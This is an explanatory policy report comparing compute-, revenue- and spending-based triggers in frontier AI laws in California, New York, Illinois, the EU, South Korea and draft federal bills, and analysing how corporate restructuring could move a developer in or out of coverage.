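# Entity-Based and Activity-Based Rules for Frontier AI, and How Well Each Withstands Corporate Restructuring

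## What entity-based and activity-based rules are

An entity-based rule applies to an organisation because of the organisation's own attributes, such as its name, revenue, spending or legal status. An activity-based rule applies because of something that someone does or makes. Financial regulators have long argued over which kind suits banks and the firms that compete with them. Lawmakers now face the same choice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, three US states and the European Union have statutes on such models. Every such statute needs a trigger, the condition that determines whether its duties apply to someone. A company can sometimes avoid a trigger by restructuring, and some triggers are easier to avoid this way than others.

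### One developer, six triggers

Suppose a company called Merrow trains and sells a single large AI model. It has 400 employees and earned $700 million last year. A legislature that wants Merrow to publish a safety plan has at least six ways to write a law that covers the company.

An entity-based rule covers a company because of its name, size or legal status. A law could list Merrow by name, as governments do with sanctions. It could instead cover every AI company above a certain size, such as $500 million in annual revenue, or every company with a certain legal status, as banking law does with holders of a bank charter. Any of these rules would still cover Merrow in a year when it trained no models.

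The legislature could instead cover anyone who trains a model with more than a given amount of computation, or anyone whose model shows a given capability, such as finding serious flaws in software. It could also cover anyone who puts a model to a listed use, such as screening job applicants. These rules are activity-based, so they would also cover a university or a car maker that did the same thing. A rule on use would apply mostly to Merrow's customers.

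*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sorts rules into entity-based, model-based and use-based. Model-based and use-based rules are both activity-based in the broad sense, since each depends on something made or done. A spending threshold can be either entity-based or activity-based. The paper's sample trigger, spending of more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, is entity-based because it counts spending across the whole company. A rule for any model that cost more than $100 million to train would be activity-based, because it depends on the cost of a single model.

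Most triggers rely on a numerical threshold, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value. They group the possible quantities by whether they describe the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact after release. These quantities become known at different times. Merrow can estimate its computation before training begins, because it has to budget for it. It can measure what the model is able to do only once the model exists, and it can count users only after release. A duty to take precautions during training therefore cannot sensibly depend on a quantity that becomes known only afterwards.

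Thresholds also differ in who can check them. Outsiders can rerun a capability test, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm the amount of computation, but only Merrow may know the size of the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best, but notes that regulators more often use thresholds of computation, revenue or spending. Practical considerations like these are probably part of the reason.

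### Training compute

Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes a vast amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

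If Merrow ran 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the sum would be:

30,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just above the threshold in the US state laws, 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). The law firm Cravath (2026) explains that a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs more operations, other things being equal, and that training on images and sound as well as text can add more. The model's design and training method can greatly raise or lower the total.

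An outsider checking Merrow's figure has to estimate it from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* publishes such estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Even the estimates Epoch rates "confident" have a 90% range of a factor of three in each direction, and for "speculative" ones the factor is about 31. A threefold error around Merrow's true figure runs from 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^26, so an outsider could not tell even from a "confident" estimate which side of the threshold Merrow is on.

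The question of what work to count comes first. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed conventions, such as leaving out abandoned training attempts, would let developers omit substantial parts of the development process.

### What triggers a law and what its duties are about

Who a law covers and what it requires of them are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The answers don't have to match, but they often do. In US drug regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, the individual product triggers the requirements, and the requirements concern that product.

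A law's trigger can be a single model even when its duties cover the whole company. For example, a law could apply to Merrow because it trained one model above a compute threshold, and then require it to vet all its staff, protect its research secrets and appoint a risk officer. A law could also do the reverse, applying to Merrow because of its revenue and requiring a separate report on every model before release. California's SB 53, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains elements of both.

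The financial literature often uses the same two labels to describe a rule's duties rather than its trigger. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify a measure by what it constrains. They treat a technical standard for payments as activity-based if it applies regardless of the provider's other business, and a minimum capital requirement as entity-based because it limits a bank's funding in relation to its lending and so constrains a combination of activities. By that usage, a law triggered by any large training run could count as entity-based if its duties concerned the company as a whole. The rest of this report uses the labels only for triggers.

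The trigger determines whether restructuring takes Merrow outside the law. The duties determine how much Merrow could gain by leaving and what remains for the law to regulate. For example, if Merrow hands its model to a sister company but keeps the security team that guards it, a law with company-wide duties may now apply to the sister company, which has the model but no security team.

### Why the law treats each company as a separate person

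A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. In *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Ltd. v. King* (2001), the US Supreme Court said the basic purpose of incorporation is to create "a distinct legal entity." A company that controls another, usually by holding most of its voting shares, is the parent, and the controlled company is its subsidiary. A company's affiliates include the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and any company that has the same controller. The test for control differs from law to law.

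Limited liability means that shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts, even when the shareholder is another company. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019), a study of industrial pollution, explains that where liability is truly limited, a parent does not bear clean-up costs beyond the value of its subsidiary's assets. Likewise, if an AI subsidiary owned little more than a lease and some laptops, its parent would not have to pay the part of a fine that exceeded the value of those assets.

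The legal separation between a company and its owners covers more than debts. Pargendler (2024), in *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness*, uses "regulatory partitioning" for the separation of all their other duties, penalties and legal characteristics. A company with thousands of shareholders could hardly function if it took on the nationality, non-compete promises and legal bans of each one. That concern is much weaker when a shareholder controls the company, and Pargendler shows that exceptions for such shareholders are common in many areas of law. Lawyers go wrong when they assume that a company distinct from its owners is also sealed off from them. Pargendler prefers to think of the company as a "semi-permeable membrane", with legislatures and courts choosing what passes through.

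Where the legislature has not specified whether to treat related corporations as one entity, the law treats them as separate by default, and can do so even when they are closely linked. Mayer (2024) explains in *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics* that US tax law generally does not attribute one nonprofit corporation's lobbying to another, even if the two have identical boards and share staff and offices, as long as they divide the shared costs reasonably.

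The case closest to the problem of AI laws is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the US government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up waste from its subsidiary's chemical plant. The statute made the "operator" of a polluting facility liable. Justice Souter, writing for the Court, held that a parent could be directly liable if it took an active part in running the plant itself. Controlling the subsidiary was not enough unless there were grounds to "pierce the corporate veil", which means setting aside the legal separation between a company and its owners, typically because the owners have abused it. The statute had no provision on owners' liability, and the Court required a statute to address the basic rule that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts directly before displacing it.

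Ownership in this case is a fact about entities, and operating a plant is an activity. By analogy, a law covering anyone who "trains" a large model might well apply to Merrow's parent, without a special clause, if the parent's own engineers ran the training. A law covering companies above a certain revenue would probably need explicit wording before a court added the parent's revenue to Merrow's.

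### Restructuring, avoidance and evasion

Restructuring means changing who owns, controls, houses or carries out an activity while the activity largely continues. Merrow would be restructuring if it moved its training team into a new subsidiary, but not if it stopped training models. If a law stopped applying to Merrow in the second case, that would not be a gap in the law's coverage.

Avoidance is the lawful arrangement of affairs so that a rule does not apply. Evasion is breaking a rule that does apply, or concealing the breach. Suppose a law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Merrow would be avoiding the law if it transferred half of its research to a genuinely separate company and the spending of both was reported truthfully, provided the law did not add the two together. It would be evading the law if it kept paying for all the research and hid half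 of the spending in its accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's phrase "bad faith evasion" through "accounting shenanigans or corporate engineering" covers both. The difference matters for remedies, because an inspector with access to the books can deal with false accounts, but open and truthful corporate engineering stays lawful until a legislature writes a rule against it.

Many restructurings have nothing to do with regulation. Merrow might put its research into a subsidiary to bring in an outside investor, to protect the rest of the business from lawsuits or to pay less tax. The result could look the same on paper as a split designed to escape an AI law, and it would affect coverage in the same way.

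Proving which of the two it was is difficult because many people contribute to a company's decision. The lawyer who proposed the split may have had the AI law in mind, while the directors approved it for tax reasons and the investor cared about neither. The evidence is in the company's own files, some of it protected as legal advice, and a careful board will record the business reasons. Wanting to keep legal duties apart is also not suspicious in itself, since Pargendler counts it among the main reasons people form companies.

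Ball and Ramakrishnan are more hopeful, arguing that so few companies work at the frontier that attempts at bad-faith evasion would be particularly obvious. A regulator would probably notice if one of a handful of developers split in two. But if the law depended on motive, the regulator would still have to prove in court that the company split to evade the rules, even if the company offered a plausible business reason. A law can instead depend only on the result, for example by adding together the spending of all affiliates.

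Companies in other regulated fields have changed their position under a rule by five kinds of move, each of which has a counterpart in AI:

- **Redesigning the activity:** the company reaches a similar result by a method that the rule does not count, or counts for less.
- **Splitting:** the company divides itself or its project among several legal persons, so that each falls below the threshold.
- **Selling down ownership:** an owner reduces its stake in a company to below the level at which the law connects the two.
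- **Relocating or changing status:** the company moves its headquarters to another country, or gives up the licence or legal form that brought it under the rule.
- **Transferring staff and technology:** one company hires another's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company, so that no merger takes place in the legal sense.

### What "robust" means

A rule withstands a corporate restructuring if it still covers the activity afterwards, or if restructuring would cost the company more than complying.

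A chart in the IMF's *Effective Shadow Banking Regulation Must Cover Activities and Entities* (2014) illustrates the first half of the test with a grid of financial firm types and activity types. A rule that covers one type of firm fails when the activity moves to another type of firm, although a rule on the activity would still apply. A rule on one activity fails when firms switch to a different activity with much the same economic outcome. For Merrow, the first case would be giving the training run to another company, and the second would be keeping the run but changing how it works.

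In the grid, an activity-based rule covers everyone who carries on the activity. Such broad coverage is rare in practice, at least in American finance, according to *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Borio and colleagues give the example of limits on loan size relative to property value, which concern an activity but may apply only to banks, leaving other lenders free to make the same loans. Such a rule has a hybrid trigger, which combines an entity condition with an activity condition. A company can escape a hybrid rule by avoiding either condition if the rule requires both, but it must avoid both if either is enough to trigger the rule.

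The second half of the test is about cost, so it depends on the duties as well as the trigger. Suppose that publishing and following a safety plan costs Merrow $10 million a year, and that splitting its research team would delay its next model by three months and lose $100 million in sales. Merrow will publish the plan, even if the trigger is easy to escape on paper. If the law instead required a licence that took a year to obtain, the same split might cost less than complying, and the trigger would no longer be robust.

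## How frontier AI laws decide whom they cover

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and all three laws combine the same compute and revenue thresholds. The European Union sets a lower compute threshold, ignores revenue, and lets officials add other models one at a time. Congress has not passed a comparable law, although several drafts circulated in Washington during 2026. The texts are so similar that what a company would gain by restructuring often depends on a few words.

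### California's three definitions

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In the copy held by AGORA, three definitions determine whom the law covers. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data that can do many different tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

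The first two definitions are activity-based. They apply early, because they include a developer that "intends to use" the necessary compute. Merrow would be a frontier developer from the day it began a run it planned to take past 10^26. Frontier developer status under these definitions also doesn't expire, so a company that trained one such model in 2026 and none afterwards keeps it.

The revenue test is entity-based and is applied anew each January. A start-up whose sales jump from $50 million to $2 billion stays out of the upper tier until the following year. A laboratory funded by investors rather than sales could train the largest model in the world and never enter the upper tier, unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

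SB 53 imposes some duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report with a contact address, the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a serious danger, or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or evades control.

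Large frontier developers must also write, publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their unreleased models and decide whether a model is safe to release. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

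SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A smaller frontier developer that hid a safety incident would be breaking the law but would not face these penalties. Its safety staff could still sue over retaliation and ask a court for an injunction.

### What California adds together

SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and all its affiliates, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Companies count as affiliates whether the control between them is direct or runs through intermediaries. If Merrow moved its training team into a new subsidiary, Merrow Labs, with no revenue of its own, Merrow Labs would become the frontier developer. Merrow's $700 million would still count, so Merrow Labs would be a large frontier developer from the start.

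Merrow's revenue would put its subsidiary, Merrow Labs, in SB 53's upper tier, but Merrow itself would have no duties under the law unless it had also trained a frontier model. Merrow Labs would be responsible for the framework, the reports and any fine.

SB 53 aggregates compute differently. It adds the compute used in a model's original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to the model. It does not add compute across affiliates. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use, and an affiliate is legally another person, which matters if two affiliates share a training run.

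SB 53 also leaves "control" undefined. A wholly owned subsidiary is an easy case. But suppose a start-up with $200 million in revenue has trained a frontier model, and a technology company with $100 billion in revenue owns 35% of its shares, appoints three of its seven directors and can veto its budget. Lawyers for the two companies could reasonably argue either side of whether this amounts to control. The start-up is a large frontier developer if it does, and otherwise falls in the lower tier, outside the penalty clause.

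### New York, Illinois and groups "acting in concert"

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's SB 53, but a 2026 amendment replaced most of it with SB 53's wording. The amending bill, in the version before the New York State Assembly (2026), has the same compute threshold and revenue test as SB 53 and also leaves "control" undefined. It adds a definition of "person" that includes companies, partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert." The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same phrase in the version that the state Senate passed.

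If two unconnected companies agreed to train one model together, the phrase "acting in concert" could let New York treat them as a single person that had trained it and count the compute of both. The rule would be awkward to apply because the bill does not define the phrase, and a cloud company that only rents chips to a developer presumably should not become part of a group. The state would also have to decide which member of a group was responsible for publishing a framework and paying any fine, since the group itself would have no website or bank account.

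SB 53 does not define "person", and neither do the general provisions of California's Business and Professions Code, to which it belongs. The older text of those provisions in Justia's *2007 California Business and Professions Code General Provisions* (2007) defines "county", "oath" and "board" but not "person". Section 16 provides that the singular includes the plural, and Counsel Stack's *California § 16* (2026) has the same wording. The state's Civil Code does define "person", as reproduced in Public.law's *Civil Code section 14*. That definition includes corporations but does not mention groups, and it applies only to words in that code.

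The Attorney General could still argue from section 16 that "a person who has trained" a model includes persons who trained it together. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. However, California's legislators have written broader definitions of "person" when they wanted them. In the alcohol division of the same code, "person" includes any "group or combination acting as a unit," according to Justia's *Business and Professions Code Section 23008* (2025). That section also lists the plural separately, which would be redundant if the plural already covered groups. Public.law's *Financial Code section 31048*, which applies to financial companies, extends "person" to people "acting in concert", but only when deciding who controls a company. A Californian court would therefore probably hesitate to treat two companies as one developer. The New York and Illinois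 laws have stronger text for doing so.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts the state's accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research. This exemption combines an entity condition with an activity condition. California's law has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, and may reach developers outside the state. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, including ownership details, before developing or operating a frontier model in the state.

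Illinois imposes the most demanding duties. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings with redactions. Most of the other duties begin in January 2027, when New York's law also takes effect. Smaller frontier developers need no audit, so the revenue test affects a company's costs more in Illinois than in California.

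### How the thresholds moved

Earlier versions of SB 53 set the revenue threshold for California's upper tier at $100 million, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, so a developer with $300 million in revenue falls in the lower tier rather than the upper one. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

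The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a clause that had already limited this power by barring the Attorney General from adding poorer or less advanced developers without a new statute. Now California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Only the legislature can act on its recommendations, so if companies find a way around the current definitions, fixing them will probably take at least one legislative session. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) lists whom the law should cover among the choices California still faces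 in implementing SB 53.

New York's original RAISE Act identified large developers partly by whether they had spent more than $100 million on compute, an activity-based test. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster, it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Some descriptions of New York's law, including Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still cite the repealed compute test.

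Merrow's training run used 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $144 million, well above New York's old spending threshold. At $1.25, the same run would cost $90 million and fall below it. A spending test therefore stops covering runs of a given size as compute gets cheaper. The revenue test that replaced it avoids this problem but, unlike the old test, does not cover an investor-funded laboratory that spends $1 billion on compute and sells nothing.

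The earlier version of the RAISE Act also had a separate category for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, with a threshold of $5 million in compute costs. CSIS suggests that legislators added the category because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, and dropped it after realising that other techniques could produce small, powerful models.

### The European Union and South Korea

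The EU AI Act determines coverage by model. CSIS describes two tiers of duties. Basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at around 10^23 operations. The heaviest duties apply to models that reach 10^25 operations or that the European AI Office designates, and they require developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Neither tier depends on the developer's revenue.

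The Act's upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", and a model that meets the threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to have it. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties continue to apply.

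The Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold. Sexton notes that it decides case by case, based on capabilities. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, benchmark performance and number of users. The EU trigger therefore depends less on a single measurement than the American ones do. It also demands more of the regulator, which has to find the model, gather evidence about it and defend its decision.

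The EU definition of a provider makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by restructuring. It covers a company that develops a general-purpose model or has one developed and places it on the market under its own name. If Merrow paid a sister company to train its model and then sold the model as its own, Merrow would be the provider. California's SB 53 instead covers the person who trained the model or initiated its training. Merrow might count as having initiated the training, but the law's wording leaves that open to dispute.

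The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For Merrow's model, which took 1.04 × 10^26 operations, the cutoff would be about 3.5 × 10^25. Another company could fine-tune that model with 2 × 10^25 operations without becoming its provider, although a new model trained from scratch with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Merrow would still have duties for the original. The state laws have no comparable rule, and their wording leaves the modifier's position unclear.

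South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models, and its enforcement decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations. A separate rule requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country if they pass any one of several thresholds, including total revenue, revenue from AI services and daily users. A large foreign company therefore can't avoid that rule just by keeping its AI revenue low.

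### Federal proposals in 2026

The federal draft with the best-documented trigger came from Anthropic. Politico published it on October 16, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that Anthropic had been circulating it to lawmakers. The draft doesn't name the company, but a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

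*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that follows the state laws' two-tier structure. Its compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states', and its revenue test is set at $500 million. As in the states, fine-tuning and other material modifications would count towards the compute total. The bill would define a frontier developer as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or begun to. The duties would be much stronger than California's. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosures, incident reports and evaluations, so the federal definitions would largely replace the state ones.

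David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," though some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. His objection has some merit. Merrow's 30,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in about ten days, for roughly $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 showed three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers may be higher, since those counts depend on what outsiders can estimate.

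The objection is weaker for companies with little revenue. The revenue test would keep them out of the upper tier however much compute they used, so the lower threshold would hurt them only as much as the lower tier's duties did. Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as chips improve and prices fall, but the same would happen later with a threshold of 10^26.

Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Their main concern was the power to block a model, which could be used only if there was a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Hashim said the draft would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. On October 20, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft. At that point,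 the draft had no sponsor or bill number, and some of its penalty amounts were blank.

Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Another bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft when DLA Piper described it in July. It would impose an audit requirement similar to Illinois's on an upper tier of large frontier developers, which would have to hire federally licensed auditors.

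### "And" triggers and "or" triggers

A company can escape an "and" trigger by avoiding just one of the conditions, so it will choose whichever costs less to avoid. An "or" trigger applies if either condition is met, so the company has to pay to avoid both.

Suppose Merrow could keep its next model below 10^26 operations, but would lose $200 million in sales because the model would be worse. It could also get group revenue below $500 million by selling a business to an unconnected buyer at a loss of $60 million. Avoiding coverage would cost $60 million under an "and" trigger and $260 million under an "or" trigger, unless one step defeated both conditions. Selling the entire AI business might do that, but Merrow would then no longer be an AI developer.

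| Law | Condition for the heaviest duties | Effect of failing part of it | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations **and** over $500 million in revenue with affiliates | Low revenue: lower tier. Low compute: no coverage | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
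| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, unless the provider rebuts the presumption, **or** designation | Low compute: the Commission can still designate the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws require a developer to meet both the compute and revenue tests only for their upper tier. If Merrow sold the business and its revenue fell below $500 million, the framework, risk summary and, in Illinois, audit requirements would no longer apply to it. It would still be a frontier developer and would still have to publish basic reports and disclose safety incidents. SB 53's definitions include frontier developers that don't meet the revenue test, so CSIS is wrong to describe the law as covering only models whose developers do. Merrow would fall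 outside the law entirely only if it had never trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.

Dropping a tier still matters because all three states reserve their main fines for large frontier developers. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day to any person who operates a "large frontier model" without filing the disclosure statement. Neither law defines that term, but the charge probably applies only to large frontier developers, since the duty to file is theirs.

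Whether Merrow would spend $60 million to reach the lower tier depends on what it would save. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so Merrow would probably save little there. Avoiding the annual audit in Illinois would save more, but hardly $60 million. The current state laws may therefore withstand this kind of restructuring mainly because they require little. If Congress attached repeated outside evaluations and possible court suspension to the same kind of trigger, losing $60 million on a sale could become worthwhile.

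Some bills set two conditions for coverage, so a developer could avoid coverage by failing either one. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. A developer that kept the cost below that amount would have had no duties for the model. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 also sets two conditions, according to CSIS. A developer must have spent over $5 million on computing for the model and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the previous 12 months. A company that moved half of its projects to another owner could fail the second condition without changing any of its models, unless the law added the two companies' spending together.

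A model enters the EU's upper tier if it passes the compute threshold of 10^25 or if the Commission designates it. Passing the threshold creates duties automatically, but a capable model below it stays in the lower tier until the Commission acts. A company might therefore put off the upper tier's duties for months by staying under the threshold, though it could not count on remaining in the lower tier. The Act generally applies only to models on the EU market, so a developer that withheld its model from the EU would generally avoid both triggers.

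Replacing "and" with "or" in current American laws wouldn't solve the problem, because a rule for anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 operations or has over $500 million in revenue would cover supermarket chains. An "or" trigger makes sense only if each condition would justify the duties by itself, as high compute and demonstrated capability both do in the EU. A state could cover companies that meet either the compute threshold or the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. That would cover a company doing frontier research by methods that need less training compute, but not supermarket chains.

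## Arguments for regulating developers and for regulating training runs or capabilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose the $1 billion spending test as part of a broader argument that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, whatever models they train. Other researchers defend triggers based on training compute or capability, and financial regulators have debated a similar question about banks for years. Each design has merits and faults even when nobody tries to evade it, so a trigger that withstood any restructuring would still be a bad one if it covered the wrong companies.

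### Training compute as a measure of danger

Compute thresholds are based on two assumptions, that more training makes a model more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. The first held up well for several years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that companies could roughly forecast a model's performance from the compute and data they put into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Regulators could anticipate advances by tracking who was buying large numbers of chips.

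Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence that this has changed is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, whereas many people had expected its next model to use far more training compute than GPT-4. o1 was much better than its rivals at mathematics and coding. A smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many leading models in those subjects, although SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would almost certainly not have covered a model that small. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1.

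Reasoning models also do better on many tasks when they use more computing power to work out an answer. That computing happens after training, so a threshold based on training compute does not count it. The threshold also does not count how many models a developer runs at once. A hundred small models working together could be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is below the threshold.

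Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. SB 1047's supporters chose the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The threshold will almost certainly cover more models over time. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, though this may prove too high, since Epoch's estimates showed only three in May 2026.

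### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers do not come from any particular model. Suppose Merrow discovers a training method that makes powerful models much cheaper to train, and a foreign government steals the description of it. That government can now build dangerous models, even though Merrow's have not changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that fails to vet its staff, one of whom sabotages its safety systems, and a second developer that quietly abolishes an internal check on such risks.

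The danger can also come from a combination of models. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly autonomous model with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has some. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the two together might be. A developer that uses a model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, creates risks that depend on its staff and other systems as well as the model.

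These examples make a good case for company-wide duties but a weaker one for an entity-based trigger, because a law could also impose those duties on any company that conducts a single large training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law designed that way would bring many of the benefits they want, and call it a sensible intermediate step. An entity-based trigger has a clear advantage only when a company holds dangerous secrets or systems without having trained a model above the threshold.

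Company-wide duties would also avoid some arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they had found, whether in a new model or an update, and report separately before decisions likely to create serious risks.

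### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier to change more slowly than their models. They counted five to ten such companies in the United States in 2025. Legislators with little technical knowledge can follow which companies spend the most on AI more easily than how training methods change, so an entity-based trigger should need fewer updates.

Their sample trigger covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The term means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can reason or adapt about as well as a typical human, or better, across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The wording is only an illustration, and legislators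 could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

The $1 billion trigger is high enough that Merrow would fall well below it even if it spent $400 million on other AI research on top of its $144 million training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan see excluding companies like this as a benefit, because it spares smaller companies the cost of compliance and lets regulators concentrate their limited expertise on the largest developers.

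They expect a stable group of companies, which is harder to reconcile with their doubts about compute. Caputo expects that if pretraining stops being the main source of progress, many more companies will produce frontier models. Some would presumably need much less than $1 billion a year. The change that makes a compute threshold less reliable could therefore make a spending threshold less reliable too.

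Ball and Ramakrishnan do consider the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. They reply that the law has developed techniques to deal with this in other fields, and name four:

- veil piercing in corporate law;
- substantive consolidation in bankruptcy, where a court pools the assets and debts of related companies;
- the integrated enterprise test in labor law, which can treat closely linked companies as one employer;
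- common control tests in banking.

They argue that similar techniques would probably work even better for AI, because evasion attempts by so few companies would be "particularly obvious."

This is an empirical claim about how courts and regulators behave, and the existence of the doctrines does not prove it. Companies have restructured to avoid taxes, sanctions and banking rules for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on how often the law stops them and how much it matters whether regulators can see what they are doing. The sample trigger also relies heavily on the doctrines because it has no clause that adds together the spending of affiliates, although the paper elsewhere refers to "related entities acting in concert."

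### What compute thresholds do well

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. One reason is that developers can estimate it in advance, so a law can require Merrow to protect its model from theft during training.

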